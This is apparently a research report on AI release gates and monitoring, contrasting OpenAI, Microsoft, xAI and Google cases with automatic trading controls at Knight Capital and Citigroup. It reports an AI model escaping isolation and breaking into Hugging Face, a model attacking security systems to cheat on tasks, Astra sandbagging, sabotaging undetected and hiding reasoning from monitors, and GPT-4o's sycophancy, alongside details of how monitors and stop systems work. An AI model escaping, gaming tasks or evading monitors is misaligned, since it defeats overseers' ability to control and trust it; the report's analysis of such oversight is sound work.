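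But the definition requires new attack strategies and well-protected targets, and one break-in doesn't establish either. OpenAI evidently did not think the incident met the definition, since it later called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical. Only the advisory group and OpenAI's leadership can decide whether a model is Critical, so the critics could not trigger the halt.

The incident also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which did not cover the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and left out some test runs in which models used tools.

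### What OpenAI stopped in August

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). This was a cautious use of the framework, because OpenAI could have waited for firmer evidence. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay to Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

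OpenAI paused only the internal activities that didn't yet meet its new security requirements, and the rest of Astra's development continued. It gave a fuller account on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards it for doing well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes what happened next.

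| What OpenAI paused | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Right after the July incident | OpenAI restored a limited way to run code, then cleared runs one by one |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | For two weeks after the July incident | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
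| Astra work that missed the new security requirements | From August 7 | A "significant number" of workloads were still on hold on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold as of August 18 | Restarted on August 28 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | On hold as of September 1 | No restart date given |

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

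Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt" means. On a strict reading, the company should have stopped all work on Astra until it had a Critical standard, and it did not. On a looser reading, the halt ends as soon as OpenAI has specified suitable controls, and by August 7 it had listed several. The looser reading makes the rule very easy to satisfy, because a company could draft its requirements overnight and resume work the next day. But elsewhere in the framework OpenAI promises safeguards that reduce the risk during development, and pausing only the work that lacked them was at least consistent with that.

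It is also hard to tell which pauses the framework caused. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to the July incident but told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. OpenAI would probably have stopped some of the work even without the framework, because no company wants its models breaking into other people's computers.

OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18, September 1 and September 3 do not name anyone who ordered a pause or approved a restart. OpenAI writes "we" throughout and does not mention a recommendation from the advisory group or a review by the board. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated.

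In these accounts, people stopped the work. OpenAI describes engineers moving research jobs into more secure environments and examining them one at a time, and nothing suggests that a system blocked Astra from running because an approval was missing.

The monitoring announced on August 18 also relies on people. Automatic detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are "expected to pause the activity" if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This default is sensible, since staff who are unsure should stop the model. But even if both deadlines are met, a model could keep running for about an hour after the system first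 detects a concern.

### The release of Astra

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

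In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm." It released the model two days later.

OpenAI had evidence for this. When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, while Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test modeled on the July incident, in which a model given a very hard task could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

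OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall. Still, monitoring is supposed to catch the model if its alignment fails, and it became less dependable while OpenAI was relying on it more heavily.

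"Sufficiently minimize" has no numerical threshold, so an outsider can't easily say whether 91.5% is enough, or how much a less readable chain of thought should count against the release. For Critical models, the framework didn't even list example safeguards. OpenAI worked out the requirements during August, tested its own model against them and decided that it had passed. It restarted its largest training run four days before it told the public that Astra was Critical.

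The written rule still had some effect. OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold more than a year earlier, and it disclosed its suspicion that Astra had crossed the threshold within a day. Some of the work then stopped for weeks. Without a written threshold, the company could have described the same test results as an impressive new feature.

### Limits on customers and limits on OpenAI

Astra came with many technical limits, most of them on customers. At launch, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version of the model that refuses more requests.

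Another monitor checks for actions the user has not authorized. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, so the pause is a soft block. For developers who use Astra through their own software, the task stops, so the pause is a hard block. None of these limits would have prevented OpenAI from releasing Astra too early.

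OpenAI also limited its own use of Astra. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and monitored all of its reasoning and actions. The release overview also mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use." This sounds like a release gate for internal deployment, but OpenAI does not explain there whether software withholds the model until it passes or staff are told to wait.

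In November OpenAI described a control that clearly works through software. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, OpenAI built it partly because an alert had not led to the expected stop.

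A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how a stop works:

1. A monitor, itself an AI model, spots a problem in a research job. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop the job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
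4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds happens because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is back, so a researcher can't get around a stop by disabling Control Room.

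Control Room is a strong hard block, but it is not a release gate, which would block every model until it was approved. Control Room blocks a research job only if someone flags it, so an unflagged job can run even if the model has never had a safety review. The system also covers only research. OpenAI has separate ways to take down models that serve customers, but these apply after a model is released and do not prevent its release.

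On November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, OpenAI's isolation controls failed, and no monitor was running on the model that got out. Under the new arrangement, a similar escape should at least trigger a stop without waiting for someone to respond to an alert.

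The written framework has changed more slowly. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule could become a release gate for training if software checked for the documents. OpenAI offered only initial guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

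OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. The advisory group will review the changes and make a recommendation, and leadership will decide whether to adopt them. Until then, OpenAI is selling a Critical model under the existing version, which requires it to halt development until it has specified a Critical standard but still does not contain one.

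## Reviews skipped or overruled at Microsoft, xAI, Google and OpenAI

The dispute between OpenAI and its critics over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what a rule required. In four simpler, earlier cases, a review or safety document should have come before a launch, but users got the product anyway. Microsoft tested a model without its safety board's approval, someone at xAI changed a chatbot's instructions without review, Google published a safety document three weeks late, and OpenAI launched an update that some of its testers had doubts about.

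### Microsoft's tests in India

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A model that reached a capability threshold agreed on by the two companies needed a review before its "first release or downstream deployment." The board reviewed detailed staff records of the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the product built on the model. It wrote that several models, including GPT-4, had gone through the board's process.

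Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged in June 2024 that Microsoft had tried GPT-4 on users in India without the safety board's approval and hadn't mentioned it. The allegation appeared in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald also carried. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing there in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased model. The board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely toward users and, according to Kokotajlo, did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling the product out more widely.

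Kokotajlo's account was partly secondhand, and Microsoft denied it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, said the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft has since confirmed that it did test GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site summarizing a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

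In February 2023 the new Bing told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Users in India had apparently met similar behavior during the test months earlier, Fortune (2023) reported. A Microsoft executive first insisted that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type," then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases, according to Semafor. If a safety board had approved the test, it might first have asked who would read the complaints.

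OpenAI's directors were badly informed too. Tasha McCauley heard about the India test informally, after a board meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Altman had also told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but another director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. If the directors had had access to a signed record of each approval, they wouldn't have had to rely on Altman's word. The India test was one of the warning signs that led them to fire him briefly in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

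Microsoft changed Bing itself, for example by limiting the number of exchanges in a session to keep conversations from drifting. Neither company appears to have announced that Microsoft's servers would now block models the joint board had not approved.

Microsoft does sometimes hold a model back after a review. In August 2025 its red team, specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses, reported "ugly" findings about xAI's Grok 4. *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Microsoft then offered the model on Azure only to selected customers. Earlier that year its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hurried a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through testing and onto the same platform, so how cautiously Microsoft released a model evidently depended on what its leaders wanted.

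### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot receives a system prompt, a set of written instructions, before each conversation. Changing the prompt takes no retraining but can alter the answers every user gets. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required a code review for changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X without going through xAI's review process. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, reported that Grok then replied to dozens of posts with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the posts were about something else. In a statement the next day, quoted by VentureBeat, xAI wrote that the change had instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that its review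 process "was circumvented in this incident."

xAI had dealt with a similar change three months earlier. In February, Grok's instructions briefly told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering leader at xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI explained both incidents the same way, as an unauthorized modification. After the first one, xAI knew that a single employee could rewrite the instructions of a public chatbot. In May somebody was still able to do it.

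This time xAI announced three changes. It published Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. This is a detective control, and outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using. A new monitoring team would work around the clock to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed, which is also a detective control. xAI also promised extra checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which would be a preventive control if software enforced them. The company didn't explain how the person had got past the existing review, so it's hard to judge whether the new checks closed that route. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

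### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it its most intelligent model. It did not publish a model card at the time. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, test results and known risks. Google researchers had helped introduce model cards in 2019, and in 2023 the company had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, after critics complained that it was missing.

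Google said it had not yet published the card because the release was "experimental." Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was generally available. But by the end of March, people with free accounts could already use it.

Because Google published the card late, outsiders had only the company's word for three weeks that it had run the tests, and they couldn't see the results. The delay doesn't show that Google skipped any tests.

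Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar dispute in February 2026 over an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance." When the Midas Project asked about them, a Google spokesperson said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

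Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along. The score doesn't prove it, because the same model can score higher with more thinking time. But the public was already using Deep Think, and outsiders were again trying to work out what Google had tested.

OpenAI also left out a document in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without the kind of report it had published for earlier models, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. An outside firm, SplxAI, tested the model and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse.

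### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* mentions replies that egged on users who seemed to be having psychotic episodes, and one that encouraged someone to emotionally abuse a partner. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

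OpenAI had reviewed this update before launching it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the process, which had four main parts:

1. Offline evaluations measured the model on fixed sets of tasks, including math, coding and personality.
2. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and hallucination, which it used more to track progress than to stop a release.
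3. Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model. Staff called these sessions "vibe checks."
4. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their reactions and habits with those of other users.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the model. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had discussed the risk for a while and its published guidelines for model behavior discourage it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

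OpenAI then decided to launch an update that had good test results, even though a few people had a bad feeling about it. A week later, it said the decision was "the wrong call."

One problem was that OpenAI judged this update partly by a measure it had just trained the model to improve. It had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to ChatGPT's answers, and the A/B test also counted those ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The designers were less likely to be won over by agreement because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's guidelines.

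By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behavior before each launch. It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates. It hadn't proactively announced this update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

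### What an automatic gate would have stopped

The cases failed in different ways, so a release gate would have needed a different condition for each.

| Case | What let it go ahead | Condition that would have blocked it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing in India | Microsoft's system did not require the joint board's approval | A recorded approval for that model | Microsoft runs the servers and could remove the condition |
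| Grok's prompt | Someone could bypass the review | A second person's approval of the exact text | The second person might approve a bad prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing checked whether the card existed | A published card for any model open to the public | Google could publish a nearly empty card |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI gave favorable metrics more weight than testers' doubts | None based on the tests it had | The gate would have opened |

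OpenAI reportedly objected to the India test, but Microsoft had the model on its own machines. A gate that Microsoft controlled would have stopped a team that forgot to ask for approval, but to stop Microsoft's leadership, the gate would have had to require something that only OpenAI could provide.

The wording of the condition matters as much. Microsoft said it was running a "test," Google called its release "experimental," and OpenAI expected its update to be subtle. A gate based on Google's view would have required a model card only at general availability, so it would have let Gemini 2.5 Pro through without one. A better condition would require the card whenever members of the public can send the model messages, whatever the company calls the release.

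A gate that checked only the model file would also have missed both Grok incidents, because the weights had not changed. The gate would need to cover the system prompt too. But OpenAI's quickest remedy for GPT-4o was to change the system prompt on a Sunday night, and a slow approval process would have left users with the flattering version for longer. Companies therefore need a way to bypass the gate in an emergency ("break-glass" access), with a review the next day so that the bypass doesn't become the usual way to change a prompt.

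xAI later adopted a rule that software could have enforced easily. In August 2025 it wrote that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. With a gate in place, somebody would have had to enter that exemption before the launch. xAI might have done so anyway, but there would have been a record of who decided it and when.

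### Why GPT-4o is the hard case

An automatic gate might even have made things worse for GPT-4o. Test results were good and users were happy, so the gate would have approved the update and given OpenAI another reason to ignore the testers. OpenAI can now add a test for sycophancy, but it knows to do so only because the update failed in public, and the next bad update may have a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

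The alternative is to let testers' unease block a launch, which means deciding how much unease is enough. Suppose ten testers try each update, and each has a 10% chance of disliking a harmless one. If one objection is enough to block a launch, the company would hold up about 65% of harmless updates (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and staff would soon look for ways around the rule. Requiring three objections would lower the figure to about 7%, but the company would then miss a real problem that only two testers had noticed. Real testers talk to each other, so their objections would be less independent than this calculation assumes.

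A temporary hold would make false alarms less disruptive. Two objections might delay an update for a few days while someone finds out what feels wrong and writes a test for it. In April 2025, a designer who disliked the tone of OpenAI's model could have used that time to check whether the model agreed with obviously bad ideas. OpenAI might have found the problem that way, and the delay would have done little harm.

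Software can enforce a hold like that by requiring the testers' signed approvals, but it can't determine whether their doubts are justified. If the people who want to launch can dismiss the objections, the hold becomes a soft block, like the warnings that a Citigroup trader dismissed in 2022. In its account of the new process, OpenAI doesn't specify who approves a model's behavior or whether a tester can refuse approval. If the people who chose to launch in April still make that decision, the new rule lets them block an update because of a bad feeling, which they could already do.

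## Automatic blocks in trading: Knight Capital, the Market Access Rule and Citigroup

AI companies have published very little about how their hard and soft blocks perform under time pressure. Stockbrokers have a longer record, partly because regulators investigate their worst mistakes and publish the details. At Knight Capital in 2012, faulty software sent millions of orders to the market and no automatic control stopped them. At Citigroup in 2022, one mistaken order triggered hard and soft blocks at the same time.

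A broker's order system resembles the system an AI company uses to release a model. A trader decides what to buy or sell, and software splits the order into pieces and sends them to an exchange, where other people's orders may match them within milliseconds. After that, the broker usually can't cancel the trade and can only trade the other way, often at a worse price. Delays also cost money, because prices move while an order is held up and customers can switch to a faster broker. Broker staff therefore have much the same reason to resent a slow check as staff at an AI company whose competitor launches next week.

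### The rule against unfiltered access

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so other investors trade through them. By 2010 some brokers were letting hedge funds and other customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's identification code without going through the broker's systems. The industry called this "unfiltered" or "naked" access when nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them.

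The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, banned unfiltered access in November 2010. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which sets out the rule and the SEC's reasons for it, cites an estimate that it made up 38% of daily share trading. Some brokers had relied only on their customers' assurances that they had controls of their own.

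The SEC was worried about how much damage a fault could do before anyone noticed. It gave the example of an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If it malfunctions and staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Some brokers had refused to offer unfiltered access because of the danger, but the SEC thought competition could force them to offer it unless a rule barred all brokers from doing so. Anthropic now gives a similar reason for not promising to pause alone, though the brokers had a regulator that could also bind their competitors.

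Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, has applied since July 2011. These are its main requirements:

1. Software must check each order before it reaches the market. It must reject an order that would take the customer or the broker over a preset financial limit, or one that looks like a mistake because of its price, its size or its similarity to an earlier order.
2. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks, with narrow exceptions for other registered brokers.
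3. The broker must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the system complies.

The financial limit applies to all orders the broker has sent, including those no one has accepted yet. If the software counted only completed trades, a fast algorithm could far exceed the limit before the software detected it. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allow a person to check an order that a broker takes by telephone, writes on paper and trades by hand. If any electronic system is involved, the check must be automatic.

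The broker's exclusive control prevents customers from loosening their own limits. The SEC wrote that a customer who could do so would be "policing itself." But a broker that trades with its own money sets its own limits. According to the SEC's staff, choosing the amount of a limit takes "reasonable business judgment," and the broker must be ready to justify the figure.

An AI company that runs a release gate on its own models has the same conflict of interest as a broker trading with its own money, because it wants the release and also sets the conditions and operates the software. The Market Access Rule partly addresses this conflict for brokers by requiring them to keep records that the SEC can inspect and requiring their chief executives to certify their controls, much as another US law requires executives to certify their company's accounts.

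### Knight Capital's missing block

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, the New York Stock Exchange started a program for small investors' orders, and Knight had written new code to let its customers take part. The code was for Knight's router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

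The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In late July 2012, Knight installed the new code over several days on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody did. On the eighth server, the setting still switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when it should.

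On the morning of August 1, Knight had an hour and a half to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders for each one long after it had been filled.

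Senior staff saw an enormous position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, so whoever was watching had to know the limit already. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff tried to repair the router while it was trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

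In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. These positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a $2 million limit connected to the router could have stopped the trading almost at once.

Knight lost more than $460 million. The losses nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and it merged with another trading firm the following July. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

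### A rule that was already in force

The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the router failed. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The SEC found that the initial review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

Knight checked orders before they reached the router, but had too few checks between the router and the market. The 212 customer orders that went through the earlier checks were ordinary, so they passed. An AI company could make the same mistake if it checked a model when engineers submitted it for release, but not when the servers loaded it.

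An earlier accident should have prompted a wider review. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster drill, one of Knight's desks kept using the test data when real trading began on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't consider whether other systems might send bad orders for other reasons.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. He had relied on a report with a similar error, signed by eight senior employees. The SEC had estimated that a chief executive would need about five hours for the initial legal and compliance work, so it can't have expected one to find a fault in the router personally.

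The chief executive's signature gave the SEC a specific person's statement to compare with the facts. It didn't protect Knight, because the review it certified had missed the problem. The automatic limit the rule called for would probably have contained the damage even if nobody had read the emails.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Ten years later, a Citigroup trader in London made a typing error that tested several blocks at once. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. This account comes mainly from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

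On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The order system had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

A data failure then hid the mistake. The trader checked the order's size in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

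At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) lists 65 of them as hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks. The options were "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings," and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list. The table shows what happened to the basket next.

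| Stage | Kind of control | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares on each stock | Hard block | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Lower limits on each stock and on the whole basket | Soft block | None | $196 billion |
| Final confirmation screen | Prompt the trader could accept | None | $196 billion |
| Entry to the trading system | Automatic rejection for missing data or closed markets | $7 billion | $189 billion |
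| Checks during trading | Automatic suspension | $163 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Cancellation at 9:10 | The trader's own action | Everything still unsold | $1.4 billion already sold |

The trading system was spreading the sales over the day, which is the main reason so little was sold in 14 minutes. Even so, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

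The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Hard and soft blocks on the same order

The trader, the order and the pop-up were the same for both kinds of block, which makes them unusually easy to compare. The soft limit of $50 million on a single stock stopped nothing. The hard limit was 40 times as high and, together with the limit on the number of shares, stopped 56% of the basket's value.

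Soft blocks might have looked better in this case if the pop-up had been well designed. Traders had to scroll through the list 18 lines at a time to read every warning. The most useful warning, about the total value of the basket, was at the bottom, and because of the missing price data it showed only that the value could not be found. The FCA believes that well-designed warnings can make traders pause and reconsider.

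But the next screen was much clearer and showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion. The trader was trying to sell $58 million, less than a three-thousandth of that, and still clicked "OK." Better presentation might have helped, but this message was already short and showed the right number.

Habit is a likely explanation, since someone who has dismissed a warning many times without harm has little reason to read it the next time. After a smaller error on the same type of desk in November 2020, a trader told Citigroup that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

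We can't tell from one accident how often soft blocks fail, because regulators don't publish notices about the times a trader sees a warning and fixes the order. But the case does show that a soft block can fail to stop an order thousands of times larger than intended, even when the person dismissing the warning has no wish to break the rules.

The staff who were supposed to detect the error also missed it. The team that normally watched for problems was on leave and had handed monitoring over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but didn't escalate them. Its staff were phoning colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen.

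A second team used a system that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the sale, got no reply and followed up four hours later. The trader had found the mistake at 9:07 while looking at the desk's positions.

### Who could change the limits

Citigroup already had a block that would have stopped the entire basket, but it had not installed it in London. Its New York desk had used this hard limit on a basket's total value since May 2013, and by 2022 the limit was $4 billion. Citigroup added it in London within 11 days of the accident. Another hard limit, based on a stock's normal daily trading volume, would also have blocked all the orders, but it applied only to orders sent by a different route.

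The hard limit of $2 billion per stock was also far too loose. The intended sale averaged about $166,000 per company, so an order could be 12,000 times the intended size and still pass. Three days after the accident, Citigroup lowered the limit to $250 million.

Another check in the trading system suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the trigger from 5% to 15%. That was a reasonable response to an unusual market, but nobody reviewed the new figure for more than two years. At 15%, the check suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. If staff had given the change an end date, they would have had to justify extending the higher limit.

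In another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders could change the maximum order size themselves, although changes required approval from a risk committee. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes without approval, 31 of which raised the limit. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the traders didn't know they needed permission. A hard block gives little more protection than a soft block if the person it restricts can change its limit.

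Citigroup had also received warnings about its soft blocks. In August 2020 its internal auditors found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate, including in the order system that failed in 2022. Reviewing overrides could have shown managers much earlier that traders were routinely clicking through the pop-up, although it wouldn't have stopped the sale that morning because a review comes after the override.

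FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports the same weakness at TD Securities, which had no adequate system for recording and reviewing overrides of soft blocks until July 2025. The firm agreed to an $85,000 fine. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which appears to describe the same settlement, adds that the broker set one price limit at 5%, above the exchange's 3% guideline, and gave no reasonable explanation for the difference.

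### When a block stops a good trade

When the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, it acknowledged that checking every order would slow trading and raise costs, and might push out some smaller firms. It estimated that a broker would spend about $51,000 on average to build or upgrade its system, but some firms predicted costs of more than $1 million a year.

Brokers also worried about blocking intentional orders. Two identical orders might come from a software fault or from a customer who wants to buy twice. The SEC let brokers consider a customer's usual behavior when deciding what counted as a duplicate.

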